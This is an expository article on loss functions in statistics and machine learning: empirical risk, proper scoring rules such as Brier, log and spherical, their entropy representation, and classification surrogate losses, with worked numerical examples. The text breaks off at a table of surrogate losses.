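# Scoring rules, regression losses and negative log-likelihood as parameterised loss functions

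## Losses, risk and the parameterised loss function

In statistics and machine learning, a loss function takes a prediction and the outcome and returns a number measuring how bad the prediction was. Meteorologists grade probability forecasts with losses called scoring rules. Analysts who predict a quantity, such as the price of a house, use regression losses, of which squared error is the most familiar. Statisticians who fit a probability distribution to data usually minimise the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the fitted distribution assigns to the data.

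Scoring rules, regression losses and negative log-likelihood have largely separate histories but share a mathematical form. In each case, we choose a set of candidate models, assign a penalty ℓ_f(z) to each model f and possible outcome z, and look for the model with the lowest average penalty. They differ in what that model estimates and in whether its output can be read as a probability.

### Outcomes, losses and risk

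An outcome z is whatever one observes, either a single thing, such as tomorrow's rainfall, or a pair (x, y) of an input and a label, such as a house's description and its sale price. The standard theory treats outcomes as independent draws from one true distribution Q, which the learner does not know. Rosasco (2025), in *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels*, concedes that this assumption is strong, but the fundamental results rest on it. The learner chooses a model from a model class F, such as all straight lines or all neural networks of a certain shape.

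The loss ℓ_f(z) is the penalty that model f incurs when outcome z occurs. The risk of f is its expected loss under the true distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ_f(Z)], with Z drawn from Q.

If Z can take only a few values, this is a weighted sum, the loss at each value times the probability of that value. Nobody can compute the risk without knowing Q, so the learner works with the empirical risk instead, which is the plain average over a sample z₁, …, zₙ:

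R̂(f) = (ℓ_f(z₁) + … + ℓ_f(zₙ)) / n.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the f in F with the lowest empirical risk. It needs no separate definition of risk if the risk is written as a function of both a model and a distribution, as in *Proper-Composite Loss Functions in Arbitrary Dimensions* (Cranko, Williamson and Nock, 2019). The empirical risk is then the risk under the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each observed outcome.

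Two further quantities help us judge how good a given risk is. The excess risk of a model f is R(f) minus the lowest risk in the model class F. Grünwald and Mehta (2016) use this definition in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* and make the customary assumption that some model f* in F attains the minimum. The Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss that any model could attain, whether or not it is in F. It depends on the true distribution and the loss, and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) treats it as a natural measure of a task's difficulty. Some tasks have a high Bayes risk because their outcomes are noisy, and better modelling cannot reduce it.

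Authors do not agree on these names. Cranko and his co-authors attach "Bayes risk" to the lowest risk within F. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis on substitute losses for classification, measures "excess error" from the lowest risk over all functions and then splits it in two:

excess over all functions = (R(f) − lowest risk in F) + (lowest risk in F − Bayes risk).

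The first bracket is the estimation error, which is the excess risk as Grünwald and Mehta define it. The second is the approximation error, which comes from choosing F. More data can reduce the estimation error, but only a different model class can change the approximation error.

### From a loss on predictions to a loss on models

Most introductions to supervised learning write the loss with two arguments, L(f(x), y), which compares the model's prediction f(x) for an input x with the true label y. Vladimir Vapnik set up the problem this way in the early 1990s. His *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes a generator that produces inputs, a supervisor that labels each one, and a learning machine that can implement a fixed set of functions. Learning means choosing the function with the smallest expected discrepancy from the supervisor's labels.

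The parameterised loss is one step away. Define

ℓ_f(x, y) = L(f(x), y).

L(f(x), y) and ℓ_f(x, y) have the same value but group the symbols differently. The arguments of L are a prediction and a label, so the model appears only through the one value it produced. ℓ_f is a function of the whole outcome (x, y), with the model as an index. For example, under squared error the line f(x) = 2x has the loss function (y − 2x)², which assigns 1 to the outcome (1, 3), 0 to the outcome (2, 4) and some number to every other point of the plane. The line f(x) = 3x has a different function, (y − 3x)². A model class therefore becomes a collection of functions on the outcome space, one for each model, and learning means finding the one with the lowest average. Cranko and colleagues define a parameterised loss as a map that takes each model to a function on outcomes.

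Writing the loss as ℓ_f(z) instead of L(f(x), y) matters because some problems have no label to compare with a prediction. When we fit a density to rainfall measurements, for example, we have outcomes but no inputs, and the prediction is an entire curve. This fits L(f(x), y) only awkwardly but fits ℓ_f(z) directly. For the same reason, *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) uses a general setting in which the loss is a function of only the outcome and a parameter. Grünwald and Mehta represent a learning problem as a triple of the true distribution, the loss and the model class, so changing any one of them changes the problem.

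### Vapnik's three problems

Vapnik's overview singles out three main learning problems and shows that each is a special case of minimising a risk from data.

| Problem | Outcome z | Model f | Loss ℓ_f(z) | What ERM becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | (x, y), with y equal to 0 or 1 | a function that returns a label | 0 if f(x) = y, otherwise 1 | fewest errors on the sample |
| Regression | (x, y), with y a real number | a function that returns a number | (y − f(x))² | least squares |
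| Density estimation | z, with no label | a probability density p_f | −log p_f(z) | maximum likelihood |

Least squares and maximum likelihood, in the last column, were classical methods with separate justifications long before anyone spoke of empirical risk. In this setting they are the same procedure with different losses. The risk under the 0–1 loss, in the first row, is the probability of a classification error.

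The existing three rows also cover conditional models, such as classifiers that output probabilities. Grünwald and Mehta take the outcome to be a pair (x, y), let each model f give a density for y at each x, and set ℓ_f(x, y) = −log p_f(y | x).

### Four outcomes under three losses

Suppose the outcomes are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with no inputs, and a model has to say the same thing every time.

Under 0–1 loss the model must predict a label. Predicting 1 is wrong on one of the four examples, for an average loss of 0.25, and predicting 0 is wrong on three, for an average loss of 0.75, so ERM chooses 1.

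Under squared error the model names a number c. The average loss is (3(1 − c)² + c²)/4, and a little algebra turns this into

0.1875 + (c − 0.75)².

The average loss is therefore smallest at c = 0.75, the mean of the data, where it is 0.1875. At c = 1 it is 0.25.

For density estimation, take the Bernoulli family, in which the model gives probability p to the outcome 1 and 1 − p to the outcome 0. The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −(3 log p + log(1 − p))/4. Setting its derivative to zero gives 3/p = 1/(1 − p), so again p = 0.75, where the average loss is 0.562 with natural logarithms. At p = 1 the average loss is infinite, because the model gives probability zero to an outcome that occurred.

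The results 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.562 are in different units, so they should not be ranked by size. The higher value of 0.562 is not evidence that the Bernoulli model fits worse. Values are comparable within a single loss.

The first two calculations differ only in the model class F. When both the label and the prediction are 0 or 1, (y − f)² equals the 0–1 loss, so squared error with F = {0, 1} is the classification problem. With F the set of all real numbers, it is the regression problem. This is a good reason to count the model class as part of the learning problem.

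The risks so far are empirical. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is 0.6 and the sample happened to contain a slightly higher proportion of ones. Under squared error, a constant prediction c then has risk 0.24 + (c − 0.6)². The learner who chose 0.75 has an average loss of 0.1875 on the sample, but a true risk of 0.2625 and an excess risk of 0.0225. The learner cannot observe the true risk or the excess risk. Error bounds address how far these can be from the average loss on the sample.

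The Bayes risk for a yes-or-no event with true probability q is the smaller of q and 1 − q for 0–1 loss, q(1 − q) for squared error, and −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) for NLL. At q = 0.75, these equal the three minima above. All three functions are zero at q = 0 and q = 1 and highest at q = 0.5, but they have different shapes in between.

### Losses with a penalty

Practitioners usually minimise the average loss plus a term that discourages extreme models, a practice called regularisation. In neural networks the common form is weight decay, which Vapnik writes as the average loss plus γ‖w‖², where w is the vector of the network's weights and γ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

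This fits the parameterised form directly. Put

ℓ_w(x, y) = L(f_w(x), y) + γ‖w‖².

Averaging leaves the penalty unchanged because it does not depend on the outcome, so the average of ℓ_w is Vapnik's penalised objective. Cranko and colleagues give the density version, −log p_θ(z) + ‖θ‖, as an example of a loss that earlier frameworks could not represent.

A loss that takes only the prediction and the target as arguments cannot include a penalty on the model's parameters. For example, every line through the origin, f_w(x) = wx, predicts 0 at x = 0, so L(f_w(0), y) is the same for all w. The penalised squared loss at that point is y² + γw², which varies with w even though the prediction does not.

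The penalty also moves the minimiser towards zero. On the four outcomes, whose mean is 0.75, the average of squared error plus 0.5c² is smallest at c = 0.5, where it equals 0.375. With a penalty of γc², the minimiser is the mean divided by 1 + γ. Anyone using the minimiser to estimate the mean has to account for this shift.

If the penalty is treated as part of the loss, the loss can depend on the sample size. Grünwald and Mehta consider an estimator that minimises the sum of the losses plus (1/η)(−log π(f)), where π is a prior weight on models and η is a learning rate. Dividing by the sample size n gives a penalty per outcome of −log π(f)/(ηn), so with η fixed there is a different ℓ_f for each n. They leave the penalty in the estimator and judge the result by the excess risk of the original loss. That seems better, because the penalty is a device for choosing a model, and whoever later relies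 on the predictions is harmed by errors but not by large weights in the model.

### What the common form gives and what it leaves out

With parameterised loss functions, the same definitions of risk and excess risk and the same principle for learning from data apply across different methods. Vapnik points out that any theory of ERM therefore also applies to least squares and maximum likelihood. A theorem about the gap between average and expected loss needs to be proved only once, for functions ℓ_f on an outcome space, instead of separately for each method.

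These definitions apply to every loss of the form ℓ_f(z), but not all of the guarantees from supervised learning do. In supervised classification and regression, a problem is learnable exactly when empirical risks converge to true risks uniformly over the class, and ERM is then enough. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, found that this equivalence fails in Vapnik's general setting. Some problems there are learnable without uniform convergence, and for some of them only a rule other than ERM may succeed.

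The notation also does not specify what a prediction means. In ℓ_f(z), f may stand for a label, a conditional mean, a probability or a raw score with no interpretation, and one cannot tell which from the value of the loss. Vapnik welcomes this in *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, a set of lecture slides. He says that the aim in classical statistics is to identify the parameters of the process that generated the data, whereas the aim in his theory is only to find a function whose risk is close to the lowest in the class, which he calls imitation.

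For many purposes, low risk is enough. A spam filter that makes few errors is a good one, whatever its internal numbers mean. But a doctor who reads "0.7" as a 70 per cent chance of disease needs a proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is minimised by the true probability. Cranko and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, one can construct a proper scoring rule with the same lowest attainable risk as a given loss. The parameterised form therefore keeps a connection with probability, but does not make it explicit.

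### One input at a time

The notation also hides something when outcomes are pairs. A model does not meet (x, y) all at once. It sees x, commits itself to f(x), and only then does y arrive. The risk has a matching structure. Fix an input x and a candidate prediction a, and average the loss over the labels that occur at that input:

C(a, x) = E[L(a, Y) | X = x].

Rosasco calls this the inner risk, and *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) uses the names point-wise risk and conditional risk. When the label is 1 with probability q(x) and 0 otherwise, it is just q(x)L(a, 1) + (1 − q(x))L(a, 0). The full risk is the average of the conditional risk over inputs:

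R(f) = E[C(f(X), X)].

Suppose the learner can choose any function. For each x, let a_x be the prediction that minimises C(a, x), and define f*(x) = a_x. No other function does better at any x, so none does better on average, which means f* minimises the full risk. Rosasco adds the technical condition that f* must be measurable, which it is. Under squared error, for example, a_x is the mean of the labels at x, so f* is the conditional mean.

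The argument turns one hard problem about functions into many easy problems about single numbers, and much of the theory of losses deals with these easier problems. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) points out that one can also ignore the distribution of the inputs, which is usually unknown. If f* is best at every x, it does not matter which inputs are common and which are rare.

The argument assumes that the value of f at one input does not constrain its value at another, and that the loss depends on f only through f(x). Every practical learner violates the first assumption because it works with a restricted class of functions. Weight decay violates the second, because enlarging a weight to lower the loss at one input raises the penalty at every input.

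The four outcomes show the effect once they are paired with inputs. Suppose the distribution consists of four equally likely input-label pairs, with labels 1, 1 at input A and 1, 0 at input B. A learner that can predict different values at A and B predicts 1 at A and, under squared error or NLL, 0.5 at B, but a learner restricted to constants must predict the same value at both.

| Loss | Lowest risk, A and B separate | Lowest risk, one constant | Difference |
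|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| NLL | 0.347 | 0.562 | about 0.22 |

For squared error and NLL the best constant is 0.75, which is not the best prediction at either input. Zhong calls the difference in the last column the minimizability gap. It is the lowest risk in the class minus the average, over inputs, of the lowest conditional risk that members of the class can reach at each input. One constant is a perfect prediction for A and another is the best possible one for B, but no single constant is best for both. Under 0–1 loss the gap is zero, because the label 1 is a best answer at both inputs (tied with 0 at B), so the gap depends on the loss as well as the class.

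Once the class is restricted, the distribution of inputs matters again. If A occurs nine times as often as B and the labels at each input behave as before, the best constant under squared error moves from 0.75 to 0.95. This is much further from 0.5, the best prediction for B alone. The unrestricted learner's predictions would not change.

The input-by-input argument fails when F is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the function that is best at every input. A small class can still contain that function. If the conditional mean is a straight line in x, for example, the class of straight lines contains the best function for squared error, and the argument holds.

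A class of functions may contain no good predictor for the whole input space but good predictors for each region of it. In the early 1990s, Vapnik therefore proposed weighting the training examples by their closeness to the input at hand and minimising the resulting local risk. On a US postal database of 9,709 training digits and 2,007 test digits, a five-layer network that minimised the ordinary empirical risk had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. The best result he reports, from a local method, was 3.3 per cent, compared with roughly 2.5 per cent for people. The local method also controlled the complexity of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fitting region by region. Methods that controlled complexity without fitting locally reached 4.1 and 3.95 per cent, which suggests that locality accounts for only part of the improvement.

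## Proper scoring rules and the entropy behind each one

A model can have a low loss and still output the wrong probabilities. Whether minimising the loss leads to the right probabilities depends on which loss is used. The theory that identifies suitable losses began in weather forecasting, and its definitions concern a single uncertain event, such as rain tomorrow, with no input x.

A scoring rule S(P, y) is a loss whose prediction is a probability distribution P over the possible outcomes, and y is the outcome that occurs. (A model with some other kind of raw output needs a link function to turn it into a probability first.) If the outcome really follows the distribution Q, the expected score of the forecast P is

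S(P, Q) = E[S(P, Y)], with Y drawn from Q.

The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q.

Every proper score has an entropy and a divergence. The entropy H(Q) = S(Q, Q) is the expected score when the forecast is the true distribution Q. No forecast has a lower expected score, so the entropy is also the Bayes risk. The divergence d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − H(Q) is the extra expected loss from forecasting P when the truth is Q. Some of the literature reverses the signs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards to maximise, so its theorems use a convex function where the loss version uses the concave function H.

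### Paying forecasters and fitting distributions

Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way to grade forecasts that forecasters could not exploit. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) describes forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", which means choosing a forecast that will score well over the one they believe. He proposed asking for a probability for each class and scoring the forecast by the sum of squared differences between those probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that gives probability 1 to a class that did not occur.

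In Brier's example, rain fell on three of ten occasions and the actual forecasts had an average score of 0.19. A forecaster with no ability to tell one occasion from another would have scored 0.42 by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time, and 0.44 by giving it 0.2. Forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored worse, at 0.6, even though no rain was the most common outcome. The Bureau tried the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributes most of the early criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could predict rain with confidence.

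Brier's calculation covers a forecaster who repeats one forecast, and the general principle came later. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed the log score in 1952, and the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy, who later designed Lisp, with the first clear statement in 1956. In 1971 Leonard Savage used proper scores as a foundation for subjective probability. He reasoned that if a person scores best on average by reporting honestly, their reports reveal their beliefs.

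In all this work the score is a payment and Q is the forecaster's own belief. She pays S(P, y) after the event, so she expects to pay S(P, Q), which a strictly proper rule minimises only when she reports P = Q. This assumes that she cares only about the expected payment. A risk-averse forecaster under Brier's rule would shift her report towards 0.5, because that brings the two possible payments closer together. An organiser who knows how she values money can correct for this by setting the payments so that her utility follows the proper score.

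Statisticians also use this inequality for estimation, with Q as the distribution that generates the data and P as a candidate model. S(P, z) is then a parameterised loss ℓ_P(z), and S(P, Q) is the risk. If the model class contains Q, then Q alone minimises the risk under a strictly proper score. We can therefore estimate a distribution by minimising the average score on a sample, which is maximum likelihood when the score is logarithmic. Gneiting and Raftery point to asymptotic arguments that the estimated parameter approaches the true one as the sample grows.

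### A 70 per cent chance

Suppose the true probability of rain is q = 0.7 and a forecaster states p. For a yes-or-no event we can write the Brier score as (p − y)², which is half of Brier's original sum over both classes. As Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, notes, multiplying a score by a positive constant does not affect properness. The expected Brier score is

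0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²,

which is lowest at the honest forecast. The absolute loss, the distance between p and y, looks just as reasonable, but its expected value is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls all the way to p = 1.

| Expected loss when q = 0.7 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
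| Log score | 0.795 | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.765 | infinite |
| Absolute loss | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0–1 loss of the thresholded forecast | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute loss, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 if they report 0.7, but only 0.30 if they report 1. The best report is 1 for any belief above 0.5 and 0 for any belief below 0.5. A model fitted by minimising absolute loss would therefore learn to output zeros and ones.

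The last row turns the forecast into a label, predicting rain when p is above 0.5, and assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label. The honest forecast has the lowest possible expected loss, 0.30. The rule is proper because, for every q, reporting q leads to the more probable label, and no label has a lower expected loss. It is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.6, 0.9 and 1 lead to the same label as 0.7 and so have the same expected loss. Low 0–1 loss is therefore evidence only that a forecast falls on the correct side of 0.5, not of where on that side it should be.

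### Improper scores that people have used

Absolute loss is the two-outcome case of a more general mistake, rewarding a forecaster by the probability or density p(y) they gave the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery give an example where the quantity follows the standard normal distribution. A forecaster who honestly reports this distribution scores 0.282 on average. One who reports a uniform density between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.383 on average, despite declaring every value outside that range impossible.

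Another mistake arose in model comparison. Suppose a model predicts a mean μ and a variance σ², and we grade it by (y − μ)² + σ². Gneiting and Raftery identify this as the predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians had recently taken up. It resembles the familiar sum of squared bias and variance. But if the true mean is m and the true variance is s², its expected value is

s² + (m − μ)² + σ²,

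and the best report is σ = 0, a claim to know the outcome exactly. Lindgren recommends the Dawid–Sebastiani score, (y − μ)²/σ² + log σ², which is lowest at the true mean and variance. It is proper but not strictly so, since many distributions share a mean and a variance.

A proper score can also become improper through later processing. Averaging is safe: Lindgren shows that the average of proper scores over many forecasts is still proper, even if each forecast concerns a different distribution. Division is not. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which compares a forecaster's average loss with that of a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain. For the Brier score it amounts to 1 minus the ratio of the two losses. Take a single day with a reference forecast of 0.2 and a forecaster who believes 0.7. The reference loses 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry,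 so the forecaster wants to minimise

0.7(1 − p)²/0.64 + 0.3p²/0.04,

and the minimum is at about p = 0.13. Her own loss on a dry day counts sixteen times as much as on a wet one, because the reference did so well on dry days. Gneiting and Raftery report that skill scores of this form are generally improper, though for the Brier version the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

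### The representation theorem

All proper scores can be found without guessing and checking, because a theorem shows that they correspond to concave functions, whose graphs never dip below the straight line between any two of their points. McCarthy and Savage gave versions of the theorem for finitely many outcomes, though Savage described his own as "figurative". *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalised McCarthy's result with convex analysis, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a simpler and more general version.

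The theorem needs one more definition. A supergradient of a concave function H at P is a function h_P of the outcome that satisfies

H(Q) ≤ H(P) + E_Q[h_P(Y)] − E_P[h_P(Y)] for every Q,

where the subscript on E shows which distribution Y follows. The right-hand side is a straight line (with more outcomes, a plane) that touches H at P and never passes below it. Where H is smooth, this is the ordinary tangent.

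The theorem covers regular scores, those with finite entropy whose expected score is never minus infinity. A regular score is proper exactly when there is a concave function H with supergradients h_P such that

S(P, y) = H(P) + h_P(y) − E_P[h_P(Y)].

It is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave.

The proof starts with a proper score. For a fixed forecast P, the expected score S(P, Q) is linear in Q because it is an average weighted by Q's probabilities. Since the score is proper, H(Q) is the minimum of S(P, Q) over P, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The function h_P(y) = S(P, y) is a supergradient of H at P. To see this, note that E_P[h_P(Y)] = H(P), so the right-hand side of the supergradient inequality equals S(P, Q), which is at least H(Q) by properness. Substituting h_P into the theorem's formula gives S(P, y).

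In the other direction, start with any concave H and a supergradient at each P, and define S by the formula. Taking the expectation under Q gives

S(P, Q) = H(P) + E_Q[h_P(Y)] − E_P[h_P(Y)] ≥ H(Q).

At P = Q the two expectations cancel and S(Q, Q) = H(Q). So S(P, Q) ≥ S(Q, Q), and the score is proper.

A proper score is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave. Suppose first that H is strictly concave and that the tangent at P also touches H at a different point Q. Halfway between them, H would be greater than the average of its values at P and Q, which is the height of the tangent there. This is impossible because the tangent never lies below H, so S(P, Q) > H(Q) whenever P ≠ Q. Conversely, suppose the score is strictly proper, and let M be a mixture of two different distributions P and Q with positive weights λ and 1 − λ. Then H(M) = λS(M, P) + (1 − λ)S(M, Q), which exceeds λH(P)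 + (1 − λ)H(Q) because M is the wrong forecast for both P and Q.

For a yes-or-no event H is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1, and the formula becomes

S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p), S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p).

The penalties for a forecast p are the heights of the tangent to the entropy curve H at p, read at the right edge of the graph if the event happens and at the left edge if it doesn't. For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 the curve has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, so the tangent reaches (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on the right and 0.7² = 0.49 on the left. If the true probability is 0.5, the expected score of this forecast is the tangent's height at 0.5, which is 0.29. The curve's height there is 0.25, and the difference of 0.04 is the divergence.

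The entropy H(q) of the thresholded 0–1 loss is the smaller of q and 1 − q, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a peak at q = 0.5. One tangent touches H along the whole of each line, so all forecasts on the same side of 0.5 have the same expected loss. At the peak, every slope from −1 to 1 is a supergradient, and choosing one amounts to choosing how to break a tie at p = 0.5. Where H is differentiable, the entropy determines the score.

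### Entropies of the log, Brier and spherical scores

By the theorem, any concave function gives a proper score. The table below lists three standard scores for m possible outcomes with forecast probabilities p₁, …, p_m and true probabilities q₁, …, q_m. In the table, ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, o_j is 1 if outcome j occurred and 0 otherwise, and all sums run over j.

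| Score | Loss when outcome i occurs | Entropy H(Q) | Divergence d(P, Q) | Cost of saying 0.9 when q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −log p_i | −Σ q_j log q_j | Σ q_j log(q_j / p_j) | 0.154 |
| Brier | Σ (o_j − p_j)² | 1 − Σ q_j² | Σ (p_j − q_j)² | 0.08 |
| Spherical | −p_i / ‖p‖ | −‖q‖ | ‖q‖ − Σ p_j q_j / ‖p‖ | 0.033 |

For the log score, the derivative of H with respect to p_i is −log p_i − 1, whose average under P is H(P) − 1, so the formula gives H(P) − log p_i − 1 − H(P) + 1 = −log p_i. For the Brier score, the derivative is −2p_i, and the formula gives 1 − 2p_i + Σ p_j², which equals the sum of squares in the table.

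The log score's entropy is Shannon's entropy, and its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its penalty depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, a property that almost no other proper score has. The Brier divergence is the squared distance between the forecast and true probability vectors. The spherical divergence is ‖q‖(1 − cos θ), where q is the true probability vector and θ is the angle between it and the forecast vector. It is zero only when the two vectors point the same way, which for probability vectors means they are equal.

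The values in the last column are in different units, like the average losses in the earlier example with four outcomes. The Brier value of 0.08 is twice the 0.04 of the yes-or-no version because it sums over both classes.

A divergence need not be symmetric. Under the log score, the divergence is 0.154 when the forecast is 0.9 and the truth is 0.7, but 0.116 when the two are swapped. Under the Brier score, it is the same in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result of Savage's that a proper score for a yes-or-no event can have a symmetric divergence only if the divergence depends linearly on (p − q)², so the Brier score is essentially the only symmetric one.

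When H is smooth, d is known in optimisation as a Bregman divergence, the gap between a function and its tangent. Ovcharov (2018), in *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence*, develops proper scores and Bregman divergences as a single concept. The Bregman form excludes some familiar measures of difference between distributions. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, of the f-divergences, a large family that includes the Hellinger and total variation distances, only Kullback–Leibler comes from a proper score. It is therefore impossible to minimise total variation distance by averaging a penalty over observed outcomes.

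### Yes-or-no events as collections of decisions

For yes-or-no events a single weight function describes the score. Let

w(p) = −H″(p),

which is never negative because H is concave. Differentiating the two formulas for S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) gives −(1 − p)w(p) and p·w(p). If a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing, integrating gives

S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc, S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc.

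The integrals have a practical meaning. Suppose a fruit grower can pay c to protect a crop worth 1, which dies if frost comes and it is unprotected. Protecting the crop on a frost-free night wastes c. Leaving it unprotected on a frosty night loses 1, of which 1 − c was avoidable, since protection would have cost c. If the true probability of frost is q, the expected avoidable loss is (1 − q)c with protection and q(1 − c) without it. Protection is better exactly when q > c, so a grower who trusts a forecast probability p protects the crop when p > c.

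The grower's avoidable loss is a cost-weighted 0–1 loss, in which a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. It is a proper but not strictly proper score for p. The two integrals add up this loss over growers with every possible c, weighted by w(c). A frost adds 1 − c for every grower whose c was at or above p and who therefore did nothing. A mild night adds c for every grower whose c was below p.

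This reading goes back to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), whose method includes every proper score and every simple two-decision problem as special cases. Gneiting and Raftery state the theorem for a general measure instead of a weight function, which also allows weight on single points. The ordinary 0–1 loss puts all its weight at c = 0.5. A score is strictly proper exactly when every interval of c, however short, has some weight.

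The weights are easy to compute from the entropies:

- Brier score: w(p) = 2, the same for every decision.
- Log score: w(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01.
- Spherical score: w(p) = (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2), which is about 2.8 at p = 0.5 and falls to 1 at either end.

One can check the formula by integrating. With w = 2, S(p, 1) = (1 − p)² and S(p, 0) = p². With the log weight, the integrands are 1/c and 1/(1 − c), so S(p, 1) = −log p and S(p, 0) = −log(1 − p).

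The divergence is also a sum over decisions. A forecast of 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 misleads only the growers whose c lies between 0.7 and 0.9. They protect when they should not, and each loses c − 0.7 on average. In general,

d(p, q) = the integral of w(c) × (distance from c to q) over all c between p and q,

and for a small error this is about ½w(q)(p − q)². The log score therefore treats an error of one percentage point near 0.01 as far more serious than the same error near 0.5, while the Brier score treats them alike. Which is preferable depends on the decisions that people will base on the forecasts, and on how the models go wrong.

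We can also use the weight to see how much freedom there is in designing a proper score. Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, proves, without assuming continuity, that the penalty when the event happens can be almost any function that never rises as p rises. Propriety then determines the other penalty up to a constant (with some leeway at p = 1). For example, absolute loss has a penalty of 1 − p when the event happens, which corresponds to w(p) = 1/(1 − p). The matching penalty when the event does not happen is −log(1 − p) − p, whereas absolute loss uses p. With the matching penalty and q = 0.7, the expected score is 0.408 at p = 0.5, 0.361 at p = 0.7 and 0.491 at p = 0.9. Absolute loss penalises confident false alarms too little, and replacing its penalty for non-events is enough to make it strictly proper.

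Philosophers study the same functions as measures of how accurate a person's degrees of belief are. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof of Schervish's theorem and relates it to the Bregman form. It also shows that a similar formula characterises proper measures for estimates of numerical quantities, where a person states an expected value instead of a probability.

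### Forecasts that depend on an input

Most models forecast an outcome Y from an input X, so they need a whole family of forecasts, one distribution P_x for each x. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem that carries properness over to this case. A score is proper if and only if, for every pair of random variables X and Y, the expected score

E[S(P_X, Y)]

is lowest when P_x is the true conditional distribution of Y given X = x. It is strictly proper if and only if this is the only family with the lowest expected score, apart from changes at inputs that have probability zero. (The theorem requires the conditional distributions to belong to the set on which the score is defined, and the score to be measurable.)

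The "only if" direction follows from the conditional risk argument, since properness makes the true conditional distribution the best forecast at each x. For the converse, let X be constant. There is then one forecast and one outcome distribution, so the condition reduces to the definition of properness.

Waghmare and Ziegel compare squared error, which recovers the conditional mean of Y, with a strictly proper score, which recovers the whole conditional distribution, including every quantile. Conversely, a scoring rule that is not proper must fail to recover the conditional distribution for some joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of forecasts.

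Like the conditional risk argument, the theorem assumes that the learner can freely choose its forecast at each input, so it does not apply to the earlier learner that had to predict the same value at inputs A and B.

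## Classification losses and the probabilities they recover

A proper scoring rule scores a probability, but most classifiers output a real number v. We code the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier predicts +1 when v is positive and −1 when v is negative. The margin yv is therefore positive when the prediction is right.

The 0–1 loss is hard to minimise because it depends only on the sign of the margin. As a function of v, it is a step with zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so the slope never indicates how to adjust the model. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) points out that minimising the average 0–1 loss is computationally intractable for many classes of functions. Practitioners instead minimise a surrogate loss φ(yv), usually with a convex φ. If v is linear in the model's weights, the average surrogate loss is then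 convex in the weights, so every local minimum is a global one and standard algorithms can find it.

### Four surrogates at one input

Consider an input at which the label is +1 with probability q. The conditional risk of the output v is

C(v) = qφ(v) + (1 − q)φ(−v).

The table gives the output that minimises the expected loss for four common surrogate losses. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, and support vector machines use the hinge loss.

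| Loss | φ(m) at margin m | Best output v | v at q = 0.7 | Probability recovered from v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | log(q/(1 − q)) | 0.847 | 1/(1 + e^(−v)) |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | ½ log(q/(1 − q)) | 0.424 | 1/(1 + e^(−2v)) |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 2q − 1 | 0.4 | (1 + v)/2 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 if q > 0.5, −1 if q < 0.5 | 1 | none |

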